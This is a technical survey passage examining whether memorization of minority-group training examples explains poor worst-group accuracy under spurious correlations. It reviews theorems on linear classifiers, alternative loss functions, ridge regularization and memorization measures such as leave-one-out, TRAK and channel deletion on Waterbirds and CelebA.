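Label noise lowered average accuracy more than worst-group accuracy on both photograph datasets. On Waterbirds, the average dropped 28 percentage points and the worst group 25. On CelebA+, the average dropped 16 points and the worst group 6. If the noise had pushed these networks toward the background or toward gender, worst-group accuracy should have fallen more than the average. The noise seems instead to have damaged the classifiers generally. Several training methods that resist label noise on the colored digits also had no consistent advantage over ERM on the photographs.

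But these networks did not closely match the theory. The team chose the version of each network with the best worst-group validation accuracy, often an early one. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, the ERM network had fitted only about a third of the wrong labels, so it was far from interpolating. Pretraining also lets a network fit the new task quickly, before it memorizes much. Qiao and Low add that the spurious feature may not be the easier one to learn in real data. In CelebA, for example, gender might be harder for a network to recognize than blond hair. Their theorem would then predict no harm, because the harm depends on the core feature being harder to learn.

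### A spurious feature that is easier to learn

Bayat and colleagues build that kind of difference into their model. They multiply the spurious feature by a scale factor *k*, so a small weight on it has a large effect and gradient descent learns it faster. Each example also has *d* noise features. Their description of the data allows noise in the core feature, but their proof sets the core feature equal to the label, so the theorem is about a perfect core feature.

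They first illustrate the idea with two cases, both with a majority fraction of 0.9 and *k* = 5. One case has no noise features. The classifier learns the spurious feature first and soon gets nearly all the majority examples right. The minority examples then account for most of the remaining loss, which the classifier can reduce only by relying more on the core feature. By the end of training, it labels new minority examples correctly.

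The other case adds the noise features. The classifier again learns the spurious feature first, but now it can fit the minority examples through their noise. The training loss reaches zero before the classifier learns to rely on the core feature, and the classifier fails on new minority examples. The two cases have the same group proportions and the same core and spurious features, so the difference comes from whether the classifier can memorize. This is the most direct support so far for the claim that memorization replaces use of the core feature, but it comes from a linear model in which the experimenters could switch memorization off.

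Their Theorem 2.2 states both outcomes for a linear classifier trained with ERM and a penalty λ on large weights. Two conditions apply throughout:

- The number of examples *n* grows without limit and λ shrinks to zero, slowly enough that λ√*n* still grows without limit.
- The majority fraction is above 0.501.

If the standard deviation σ of the noise features shrinks to zero, the classifier predicts the true label of new examples. It predicts the spurious attribute instead, for majority and minority examples alike, under three further conditions:

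- σ stays above some positive value.
- *d* is much larger than log *n*, which makes the noise of any two examples nearly orthogonal.
- *k* is much larger than σ√(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of majority examples.

These conditions cannot be sufficient as printed. With a million examples, a tenth of them in the minority, and 1,000 noise features, the number of noise features is much larger than log *n*, which is about 14. But 1,000 features can fit arbitrary labels for only about 2,000 random examples, and there are 100,000 minority examples to memorize. Under the theorem, the classifier fits all of its training examples and follows the spurious attribute on new ones, but here it could not do both. For memorization to work, the number of noise features has to grow in proportion to the number of minority examples. The illustrated cases do not depend on this point.

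The formula from the previous section shows the combined effect of scale and noise. The table is for 1,000 training examples, 100 of them in the minority, with perfect core and spurious features. It shows how much each feature contributes to the margin of a majority example under the minimum-norm separator. Memorizing an example takes a smaller weight norm when its noise vector is longer.

| Scale of spurious feature | Squared noise length | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | New minority examples |
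|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.24 | Correct |
| 5 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Correct |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.56 | Wrong |

For a new minority example, the spurious feature pushes the prediction toward the wrong label, so the classifier errs when that feature contributes more than the core feature. In the formula, this happens only when the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature and the minority training examples are easy to memorize.

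### What every version still needs

The models differ in what makes the core feature costly.

| Model | Core feature | Why relying on it is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Noisy | It misleads on a fixed share of all examples |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, geometric skew | Perfect | Fitting more examples through it takes larger weights |
| Qiao and Low | Perfect, but some labels are wrong | Its weights are larger, by assumption |
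| Bayat and colleagues | Perfect | It has a smaller scale than the spurious feature |

In all four, a spurious feature fits most of the data with small weights, the exceptions are few or can be fit separately with little added weight, and training favors small weights. The statistical skew differs because it needs only a correlation and a limited training time. It involves no memorization, so a network's reliance on the background is not by itself evidence of memorization.

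The proofs also all concern linear classifiers on features given in advance. In a deep network, whether the core feature is perfect depends on the layer. The pixels of a Waterbirds image may fully determine the type of bird, while the features the network computes from them leave some birds ambiguous. In that case, the noisy model could correctly describe the last layer even though the objection to it is correct for the pixels.

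The geometric skew can be measured, but Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a proper test needs a dataset from which researchers can remove the spurious feature, and that realistic datasets rarely allow this. Waterbirds comes close because its birds are cutouts. One could put all 4,795 training birds on a blank background, fit one max-margin classifier to the 240 minority birds and another to the whole set, and compare the lengths of their weight vectors. A large gap would mean that classifying all the birds takes much larger weights than classifying the minority birds, which is the condition these models require. If the lengths were similar, the geometric skew could not explain the failures on that representation of the images.

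## Is memorization necessary or sufficient for poor worst-group accuracy?

Memorization is not sufficient for poor worst-group accuracy, because some models fit every training example and still do well on the minority group. It is not necessary either, because small ERM models do badly on that group without fitting its training examples. Memorization could still cause the failures of particular models. For linear models, theorists have worked out fairly precisely when interpolation (fitting every training example) leads to failure.

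### When every interpolating rule fails

The theorem by Sagawa and colleagues covers only the max-margin classifier, so a better way of choosing among separators might avoid the failure it describes. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) rules this out in one setting for every learning rule that fits its training data with some minimum margin, even one that has access to each example's group label.

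The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has *d* dimensions:

$$x\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}\big(y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2I_d\big)$$

The perpendicular vectors $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ carry the core and spurious signals, and their lengths, $r_c$ and $r_s$, are the signal strengths. The spurious signal agrees with the label when θ = 1, as in a majority group, points the opposite way when θ = −1, as in a minority group, and is absent when θ = 0. The training data consist of $N_1$ examples with θ = 1 and $N_2$ examples with some other value, $\theta_2$.

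Wald and colleagues want a classifier with low error for every θ from −1 to 1, and call the highest error over this range the robust error. For a classifier that relies on the spurious signal, the robust error is the error on new minority examples. Their normalized margin is the margin divided by both the length of the weight vector and the typical length of the noise.

Their theorem holds for any $N_1$ and $N_2$ above 65, any target error ε and any margin γ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$, where *N* is the total number of examples, with a restriction on $\theta_2$. For each such choice there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which three statements hold, each with at least 99% probability:

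1. A two-stage learning rule has a robust error below ε.
2. Averaging *yx* over the training examples gives a separator with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. If the directions of the two signals are random, any learned classifier that separates the data with normalized margin γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

A separator that ignores the spurious signal exists, because $\mu_c$ separates the training data with high probability when ε is small enough. But the data do not contain enough information for a learner to pick it out from the other separators.

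### Why the theorem holds

In so many dimensions, a weight vector's component outside the span of the training examples is almost always nearly orthogonal to a random direction such as $\mu_c$, so it has a negligible effect on new examples. A useful classifier is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples, $w=\sum_i\beta_iy_ix_i$.

The signals in any single example are much weaker than its noise. To give an example a margin of γ, the classifier has to rely mainly on that example's own noise, which means memorizing it. But each $x_i$ also contains the two signals, so memorizing it adds a little of both to the weights. Let $A_1$ be the sum of the coefficients $\beta_i$ over the examples with θ = 1, and $A_2$ the sum over the rest. Then, approximately,

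$$\langle w,\mu_c\rangle\approx r_c^2(A_1+A_2),\qquad \langle w,\mu_s\rangle\approx r_s^2(A_1+\theta_2A_2)$$

If the second quantity is larger than the first, the classifier gets more than half of new minority examples wrong.

Suppose that $\theta_2$ is 0 and *w* has length 1. Each example with θ = 1 needs a coefficient of about γ, so $A_1$ is at least about $N_1\gamma$. The squares of the coefficients add up to at most about 1, so $A_2$ is at most about $\sqrt{N_2}$. Failure is then unavoidable if

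$$\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\ \ge\ 1+\frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1\gamma}$$

The condition in the proof is the same except for an extra constant factor. The spurious signal therefore has to be the stronger of the two signals, and it has to be stronger still when the margin is smaller, so a tiny margin rules out robustness only on data with a very strong spurious signal. With $N_1$ = 800 and $N_2$ = 100, the right-hand side is 2.5 for the largest margin the theorem covers and 16 for a margin a tenth as large.

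The proof's conditions are harder to meet when the training data have a true minority ($\theta_2$ = −1). With 66 minority examples, the fewest allowed, the proof requires more than 300,000 majority examples.

### The two-stage rule and the Waterbirds test

The rule that succeeds splits the data in half. On one half, it averages *yx* separately for each value of θ, which gives two weight vectors close to $\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $\mu_c+\theta_2\mu_s$, plus noise. On the other half, it chooses only the two coefficients for combining these vectors, which are too few to memorize that half. It must choose them so that positive examples have the same average score for both values of θ. If $\theta_2$ is −1/2, for example, adding half of the first vector to the second cancels the spurious signal and leaves $1.5\mu_c$.

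Wald and colleagues call this rule non-interpolating, but the target error can be so low that the rule would probably label every example in the second half correctly. It is non-interpolating only in that it cannot give every training example a margin of γ. So even in this setting, the theorem does not rule out every robust classifier with perfect training accuracy.

For Waterbirds, the team trained logistic regressions on 50 to 2,500 random features of a frozen ResNet-18, much as in the 2020 experiment. Models with about 1,000 features or more fitted all the training pictures. The team measured how often each model mistook waterbirds for landbirds on each background, and added a penalty on the difference to the training loss. The penalty narrowed the test gap for models with fewer than 1,000 features but stopped working for larger ones. In a two-stage version, the team trained one classifier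 on the pictures with land backgrounds and another on those with water, then combined their scores in a second stage under the same penalty. This narrowed the gap by an average of 20%, regardless of model size.

This modestly supports the theorem. A model that fits every training picture may treat the two backgrounds almost equally in training, so the penalty has little to correct, whatever features the model uses. The gap also differs from worst-group accuracy, because it can narrow when the model gets worse at recognizing waterbirds on water.

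### Interpolating models that do well on the minority

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study nearly the same data, with a true minority. They prove that an interpolating classifier can do well on it if the loss function is right. Their choice, the vector-scaling or VS-loss, multiplies the margin *m* by a factor $\Delta_g$ that depends on the group:

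$$\ell=\omega_g\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_g m+\iota_g}\big)$$

The weight $\omega_g$ and the shift $\iota_g$ lose their influence as margins grow, as ordinary group weights do, but $\Delta_g$ keeps its influence. In the limit, each example needs a margin of at least $1/\Delta_g$, so a small $\Delta_g$ for the minority gives it larger margins. If $\Delta_g$ is roughly proportional to group size and the signals grow fast enough with the number of dimensions, the worst-group error approaches zero, no matter how unequal the groups are. The classifier fits every training example, and it can fit a small share of wrong labels without further harming the worst group.

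On the same data, the loss with equal factors can leave the worst-group error above a fixed level. In a simulation with 200 examples and equally strong signals, that error did not fall as the number of dimensions grew, but the VS-loss reduced it to nearly zero.

The difference comes from the sums $A_1$ and $A_2$. Suppose the signals are equally strong and there are 19 majority examples for every minority example, as in Waterbirds. With equal factors, all examples get about the same coefficient, so $A_1$ is about 19 times $A_2$. The core and spurious signals then nearly cancel on a new minority example, so its average score is about a nineteenth of a new majority example's. With the tuned VS-loss, each minority example gets 19 times the coefficient of a majority example, so the two sums are equal and the spurious signal drops out of the weights. This classifier does better on new minority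 examples even though it relies more on memorized ones than the ordinary classifier does.

The two theorems differ in their assumptions about signal strength. Wald and colleagues require the spurious signal to be stronger than the core signal, while Behnia and colleagues assume that the core signal is at least as strong. The content of the smaller training set also matters. When $\theta_2$ is 0, its examples contain no reversed spurious signal to cancel the majority's. When $\theta_2$ is −1, the approximation above implies that equal sums would cancel even a stronger spurious signal, but neither theorem covers that case.

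Neural networks can also interpolate without doing equally badly on the minority, as the larger pretrained networks of Pham and colleagues did on Waterbirds.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) and trained most of their networks to 100% training accuracy. On several image datasets with an added spurious feature, such as digit color, networks trained with larger learning rates relied more on the core feature and were more accurate on test sets without the spurious correlation. For a pretrained network, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds also tended to rise with the learning rate.

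Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes. A network usually learns the spurious feature first, and large steps quickly make the network's scores large. Suppose it gets every minority example wrong and every majority example right, and the minority is 5% of the data. If all scores have size 1, the minority accounts for about 18% of the total loss. If they have size 10, it accounts for more than 99.9%, so the next steps push strongly against the spurious feature. With small steps, according to Barsbey and colleagues, a network can keep using the spurious feature and memorize the exceptions. They did not measure how many examples each network memorized, so their results show only that interpolation is not sufficient for failure.

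### Shortcuts without overparameterization

Unlike a small ERM model, a model that classifies all the minority training examples correctly but most new minority examples incorrectly has by definition memorized those training examples, at least in the informal sense. But the memorization may be a by-product of whatever made the model rely on the background.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that the underlying cause is the preference for a large margin. Their task resembles that of Bayat and colleagues, with a perfect core feature, a spurious feature multiplied by a scale *B*, and many noise features. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 300 features, a majority fraction of 0.9 and *B* = 10. It fitted every training example, but its test accuracy was about 90% on the majority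 and 30% on the minority. The model has fewer weights than training examples, so it is not overparameterized in the usual sense.

They prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature under three conditions. The training set must be large enough and less than a tenth of it can be minority examples, *B* must be large enough, and the number of features must exceed the number of minority examples by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the training set's size. The number of features can still be smaller than the number of training examples.

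But this classifier does memorize. Its 300 weights are too few to fit arbitrary labels for 1,000 examples but enough to fit about 100 exceptions. Puli and colleagues show that, on minority-group training examples, the noise features contribute more to the margin than the core and spurious features combined. Their theorem therefore shows that overparameterization isn't necessary for poor worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't show the same for memorization. The obesity classifier of Nagarajan and colleagues, with 20 features and 10 exceptions, supports the same conclusion.

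Changing the loss removes the problem in this task. If there are fewer features than examples, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must use only the core feature. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that discourage unequal margins, for example by adding a penalty on the square of the model's output. Changing the loss does not change the model's capacity to memorize, so capacity alone cannot explain the original failure.

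On Waterbirds, four such losses had worst-group accuracies of 75.9% to 80.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. On CelebA, their worst-group accuracies were 79.4% to 82.8%, compared with 72.8% for ERM. These are averages of two runs, and the standard deviation for ERM on CelebA was 9.4 percentage points. The losses also had separate settings for each class, so part of the gain may come from correcting class imbalance.

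*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) disputes that margins fully explain shortcut learning. When the penalty on squared outputs is very strong, the combined loss behaves like a squared loss, which does not bias training toward large margins. Networks trained with a squared loss still learn shortcuts.

### Regularization without memorized exceptions

The regression analysis by Bombari and Mondelli supplies a route with no memorization at all. The label is $y=x_{\text{core}}^{\top}\theta^*+\varepsilon$, where ε is random error, and the measure of reliance on the spurious feature is the covariance

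$$\mathcal{C}(\hat\theta)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\hat\theta;[\tilde x_{\text{core}},x_{\text{spu}}]),\,y\big)$$

where $\tilde x_{\text{core}}$ is the unrelated core feature swapped into the input.

With enough examples and no penalty, this covariance is zero on average, because least squares returns the true weights, which are zero for the spurious feature, plus an error that averages out. With a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared norm of the weights to the loss, the covariance is close to

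$$\mathcal{C}^{\Sigma}(\lambda)=\theta^{*\top}\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_{\text{spu}}\Sigma\theta^*,\qquad 1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}=\frac1n\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $P_{\text{spu}}$ keeps only the spurious coordinates, and $\theta^*$ has zeros added for those coordinates. The second equation defines τ, the effective penalty, which approaches λ as the number of examples grows.

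The simplest case has one core feature and one spurious feature, each a single number with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The label and attribute have this same correlation when the majority fraction is 0.95 and both labels are equally common.

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Covariance | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
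| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

Splitting the prediction between two correlated features takes a smaller norm than putting all of it on one, so the norm penalty makes the model rely on the spurious feature. This happens even with unlimited data, and the model has only two weights, too few to memorize individual examples.

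The covariance also tends to increase when variation in the spurious feature is concentrated, as when backgrounds differ mainly in how blue they are. The covariance fell when Bombari and Mondelli evened out the variation in the backgrounds of 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks.

The proof that a very wide random-features model acts like a penalized linear regression, even when λ is zero, uses the matrix of similarities between training examples:

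$$\frac{\Phi\Phi^{\top}}{p}\approx\mu_1^2\frac{ZZ^{\top}}{2d}+\tilde\mu^2I$$

Here Φ contains the *p* random features of every example, *Z* contains the original inputs of dimension 2*d*, and the constants are those in the formula for the equivalent penalty. The first term is the ordinary linear similarity. The second increases only each example's similarity to itself, as the noise numbers did in the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues. A wide model can therefore fit what the linear part doesn't, separately for each example.

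Under squared loss, memorizing the remainders with the smallest possible norm gives the same predictions for new examples as a ridge regression that leaves them unfitted. Regularization and memorization therefore describe the same solution for an interpolating model of this kind, and regularization is a separate explanation only when the model cannot memorize.

### From regression to classification

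In the task that Puli and colleagues designed, whether the model relies on the shortcut depends on the loss. With 1,000 examples, 300 features and labels equal to the core feature, unpenalized least squares has a single best solution, which gives the core feature a weight of exactly 1 and every other feature a weight of zero. Logistic regression on the same data relies on the shortcut. The logistic loss has no best solution on separable data, and gradient descent leads to the minimum-norm separator. Logistic regression therefore favors small weights even without a penalty, while least squares does so in this task only if a penalty is added.

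A positive covariance in regression does not by itself imply poor worst-group accuracy. A classifier uses only the sign of its output, so the ratio in the last column of the table matters more than the covariance. The ratio keeps rising with the penalty, while the covariance falls again at a penalty of 10 because all the outputs shrink. If both features are +1 or −1, none of the listed models would misclassify a minority example, because the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight. If the spurious feature is five times as large, a penalty above about 0.22 is enough to misclassify every minority example.

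### Experiments that would tell the causes apart

Training errors are the first thing to check. If a penalty causes the failure in a model too small to memorize, the model should make errors on the minority in both training and testing, and its reliance on the background under ERM should change with the strength of the penalty. If memorization is the cause, the training errors should disappear while the test errors remain, and under reweighting the failure should appear only once the model is large enough to fit minority examples individually. The reweighted experiments of 2020 match the memorization pattern. The small ERM models make minority errors in both training and testing, as the penalty explanation predicts.

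One could separate memorization from the preference for large margins by keeping the data and the network fixed and switching to a loss that favors equal margins. If memorization is necessary for the failure, the network should rely less on the background only when it also memorizes fewer minority pictures. If the margin preference can cause the failure by itself, the network could rely less on the background while memorizing just as much. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a measure of memorization for individual pictures, in addition to the accuracies that Puli and colleagues report.

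Intervening during training could help test whether poor worst-group accuracy comes from memorization or from the order in which a network learns its features. On Waterbirds, one could let a reweighted network learn the backgrounds first, then paste every training bird onto a new background of the same type on each pass through the data. The group sizes and the correlation would stay the same, but the network could no longer memorize a waterbird on land by the details of its background. If the network had been memorizing these examples instead of learning to use the bird, accuracy on new waterbirds on land should rise. If the early preference for backgrounds was the cause, the network should keep relying on them and start to misclassify the minority birds in training. The network might still memorize details of the birds themselves, so the experiment would also need to vary their pose, size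 and lighting.

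## Can memorization of minority images be measured?

Researchers can measure memorization in several ways, but other factors also affect each measure. The simplest measure is the gap between a group's training and test accuracy. More exact measures are based on how the prediction changes when researchers remove an image from the training set or neurons from the network. Minority images tend to score higher than majority images on all of these measures. But an image can also score high because it is rare, lies close to the decision boundary, or was learned late, and most of the experiments don't rule out these explanations.

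### Removing one picture

Vitaly Feldman's leave-one-out score does not need the separate noise numbers that defined memorization in the linear model. It measures how much less likely a model is to classify training example *i* correctly when it trains without that example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P(\hat y_i=y_i\mid D)-P(\hat y_i=y_i\mid D\setminus i)$$

Here *D* is the training set, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the score as an example's influence on itself, or self-influence.

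Suppose that researchers train a network many times with each of these pictures and many times without it. The numbers are invented.

| Picture | Correct when in training | Correct when left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard on a lake | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Mallard in a bamboo forest | 100% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Mallard in a forest, with a near-copy in the training set | 100% | 97% | 0.03 |
| Mallard in a forest that the network never learns | 10% | 8% | 0.02 |

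The network recognizes the common mallard on the lake without having trained on that picture, but it usually gets the rare mallard in the bamboo forest right only after training on it. The last two pictures have low memorization scores even though the network may not recognize mallards in forests. It can classify one of them by memorizing a near-copy, and it gets the other wrong whether or not it trained on that picture. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the core feature.

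A picture left out of training is like any other new picture to the network. If a group's training and test pictures come from the same source, the group's average memorization score should therefore be close to its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. In the earlier worked example, the best separator fitted every training example but misclassified 82% of new minority examples and 0.2% of new majority examples, so the average scores would be about 0.82 for the minority and 0.002 for the majority.

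So for a whole group, the score adds little information beyond the accuracy gap. But it also applies to single pictures, and it can detect the case raised earlier in which the 56 waterbirds on land share some detail that new ones lack. The gap would then be large, but each picture's score would be small, because the network would learn the same detail from the other 55.

Exact memorization scores for Waterbirds would require retraining the network without each of the 4,795 images and repeating each run several times. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduce the computation by training models on random subsets of the data and comparing the models that trained on a given image with those that did not.

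### Estimating the score with TRAK

Bayat and colleagues avoided retraining altogether by using TRAK, a method from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. It estimates how each training example affects a network's output, in four steps:

1. It treats the output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. This turns the network into a logistic regression. The inputs for each picture are its gradient, a list of how much the output for that picture would change with each weight.
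2. It compresses each gradient, which has one entry per weight, into a much shorter list by random projection.
3. It applies a standard formula for logistic regression that estimates how much an output would change if one example were missing.
4. It averages the results over several trained networks.

In practice TRAK uses a simplified formula, which Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, write out. Apart from its sign, an example's influence on itself becomes

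$$(1-p_i)\;\phi_i^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, $\phi_i$ is the compressed gradient and Φ contains the compressed gradients of all training examples. Statisticians call the part after $(1-p_i)$ the leverage. It is high when few other training pictures have a similar gradient. The formula estimates a change in the network's raw output, so a high score need not mean that the predicted label would change.

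Bayat and colleagues computed these self-influence scores for the Waterbirds training pictures. After ERM training, minority pictures scored higher than majority pictures with the same label. For example, waterbirds on land scored higher than waterbirds on water. Memorization-aware training, the team's own method, produced scores that were lower overall and similar across groups. Group DRO also lowered the scores somewhat, especially for waterbirds on land. The team concludes that memorization limits generalization and that reducing it helps.

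The factor $(1-p_i)$ complicates that conclusion. If two pictures have equal leverage, one with a probability of 0.6 scores 20 times as high as one with a probability of 0.98. TRAK used checkpoints saved during training, and at an early checkpoint a network that relies on the background gives minority pictures low probabilities. Their high scores could partly reflect how late the network learned them. Memorization-aware training and group DRO both emphasize poorly classified pictures, so they could lower the scores just by making the network fit those pictures sooner.

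The factor $(1-p_i)$ causes the opposite problem once training is complete. If the network fits every picture with near certainty, this factor is close to zero for all of them, so the simplified score would be close to zero even for a memorized picture.

Tong and colleagues show that TRAK can get the exact ranking of training examples wrong but still separates very influential examples from weakly influential ones. So a large difference between groups is more trustworthy than the ranking of individual images. But their main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, and the Waterbirds network has far more.

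### Deleting a few channels from a network

Another approach disables neurons in the trained network instead of changing the training set. It counts how many neurons must be set to zero before the prediction for an example changes. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tested this approach on deliberately mislabeled examples, which a network can hardly fit without memorizing them. Zeroing fewer than 10 neurons was enough to change the prediction for more than 90% of the memorized examples, while correctly labeled examples required many more.

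You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied this idea to groups. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and treated each channel, the output of one filter in a convolutional layer, as a "neuron". They then zeroed out up to three channels, chosen by largest weight or largest gradient, and measured how much each group's training accuracy changed. When they chose channels by gradient, the largest change was 11.96 percentage points for a minority group and 2.15 points for a majority group.

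On CelebA, zeroing a single channel changed training accuracy by 10.24 points on blond men and by 0.26 to 4.85 points on the other groups. The team does not report whether accuracy rose or fell. On Waterbirds, replacing the channels with random values instead of zeros lowered training accuracy on both minority groups in every setting.

You et al. interpret the result as a few critical neurons memorizing minority pictures. But before the deletions, the network had not fitted most of the landbirds on water. The last two columns of the table show the shifts after zeroing the three channels with the largest weights.

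| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Shift in training | Shift in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.83% | 35.68% | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.64% | 56.98% | 10.72 | 0.31 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 96.26% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The network misclassified 96 of the 184 landbirds on water and 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land in its own training set. The team had kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which need not fit all the training pictures. The network still had loss to reduce on 113 of its 240 minority pictures, so its failure to learn the bird better can't be explained by memorization having brought the training loss to zero.

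The contrast between 11.96 and 2.15 points could also arise if no channels specialize in the minority. When a network gets about half of a group right, many of that group's pictures are likely to lie close to the decision boundary, where any damage can change the prediction. If the margins in each group were normally distributed with the same spread, and deleting channels lowered every margin by 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy would fall by about 11.7 points for landbirds on water and 2.5 points for landbirds on land. These drops are close to the observed maximums, even though the calculation assumes the same damage to every picture.

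The gradient criterion also makes groups harder to compare, because the team chose the channels separately for each group, using that group's own loss. The two maximums can therefore come from different channels. The weight criterion avoids this problem by deleting the same channels for every group.

The comparison with test pictures is better evidence of memorization. For waterbirds on land, zeroing the three channels with the largest weights changed the number of correctly classified pictures by six of 56 in training but only about two of 642 in testing. If zeroing had lowered all margins equally, test accuracy should have dropped about as much as training accuracy, since the network got only 57% of the test pictures right before the change. The network therefore seems to have used those channels for something specific to a few training pictures. But six pictures is a small number, and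 landbirds on water do not show the same pattern when three channels are zeroed. Their test accuracy changed slightly more than their training accuracy, although zeroing one channel changed training accuracy by 4.90 points and test accuracy by 0.89.

These experiments are evidence that the network's fit to the minority is fragile, and perhaps that it memorized a few pictures. They do not show how an interpolating network behaves. Finding that out would require repeating the deletions with a network that fits all 240 minority pictures and measuring the shifts on both training and test pictures.

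### Finding the channels behind one prediction

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) looked for the channels responsible for individual predictions. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA with ERM and found a much larger gap between training and test accuracy for blond men than on average. They then took 100 images of blond men and 100 from the other groups. For each image, they used gradients to find channels that mattered a lot for that image but little for a batch of others, and removed these channels one at a time until the prediction changed.

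Predictions for blond men changed after far fewer deletions. The channels found for blond men also mattered less for worst-group accuracy on the training set than those found for other pictures. Both results resemble the earlier findings on mislabeled examples, and Nanfack and Belilovsky conclude that the network is more prone to memorize blond men.

The number of deletions has the same weakness as the group shifts, because a picture close to the decision boundary needs fewer deletions to cross it. Comparing blond men with other pictures with the same margin would remove this difference. Wrong labels could also confound the comparison. If they are more common among the blond men, those pictures would need fewer deletions on average even if the network classified the correctly labeled ones by their hair.

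Nanfack and Belilovsky's last test bears more directly on generalization. They removed the channels tied to one blond man at a time and measured worst-group accuracy on the test set, which rose in about 75% of cases. The channels that supported the prediction for one blond man therefore usually did not help classify new ones, and often seemed to do harm. We would expect this if the channels held details of individual pictures. A comparison would make the evidence more convincing, since removing a few channels tied to other pictures, or chosen at random, might also raise worst-group accuracy.

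### Scores based on the loss

Because retraining takes so much computation, many researchers use an example's loss as a substitute for its memorization score. The cumulative sample loss is an example's average loss over all passes through the training set. Another common score, EL2N, is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label, usually measured early in training.

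Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that such scores mainly reflect the spurious attribute. They analyze an idealized, infinitely wide network with separate parts for the core and spurious features, whose strengths are $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$. If α is the majority fraction, the expected margins at the start of training grow at these rates:

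$$\text{majority: }\tfrac12\big(\beta^c+(2\alpha-1)\beta^s\big),\qquad \text{minority: }\tfrac12\big(\beta^c-(2\alpha-1)\beta^s\big)$$

The factor 2α − 1 also appeared in the statistical skew. On Waterbirds it is 0.9, so the minority's margin initially falls if the spurious feature is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. When this happens, every minority example has a higher loss for a while than random guessing would give, and every majority example has a lower one, no matter how easy the bird is to recognize. A score that sums losses over training includes these early losses even if the network later fits every example.

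The scores on Waterbirds are consistent with this analysis. EL2N was consistently higher for the minority groups, and individual pictures' scores changed substantially when Fazla and Hashemi removed the backgrounds. They also scored the difficulty of the bird separately by training one network to rely on the background, training a second to learn what the first had missed, and averaging the second network's losses. This score was similar across groups, so the minority birds are probably no harder to recognize than the others, and their high EL2N scores come from the backgrounds.

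To check the bird score, they compared it with losses from networks trained on the birds alone. For the 100 pictures with the highest bird scores, the scores and losses had a cosine similarity of 0.918, where 1 means they are proportional. But losses are never negative, so even unrelated sets of losses can have a high cosine similarity, especially among pictures chosen because their scores are all high.

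A high loss score is therefore weak evidence of memorization. It can even be misleading, because a picture that the network never fits has a high average loss but a leave-one-out score near zero. The 96 landbirds on water that You and colleagues' network misclassified may be examples.

The choice of pictures to test can introduce the same bias. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which studies vision models in scientific fields, reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores by removing only the hardest 5% of training examples. On Waterbirds, 5% is 240 pictures, the same number as in the two minority groups combined. If "hardest" meant "highest loss", the selection would consist largely of minority pictures before anyone had measured memorization.

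### Do minority pictures score high only because they are rare?

Rare examples can have high memorization scores even when the data contain no misleading feature. Feldman and Zhang start from the theory that a model must memorize rare examples to reach nearly the best possible accuracy, because natural data contain many unusual cases. An unusual training image may be the only one that helps a model classify similar images. In their experiments on standard benchmarks, memorization improved accuracy on new examples.

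*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) measured memorization on images in which the digit 9 was rare. It trained 100 models, each on a random 32,000 of 40,000 examples, and compared the loss on each image between models trained with and without it. Leaving an image containing a 9 out of training raised the loss on that image by 2.41 on average and by as much as 80.38. The experiment covered rare digits but not images whose background suggests the wrong label.

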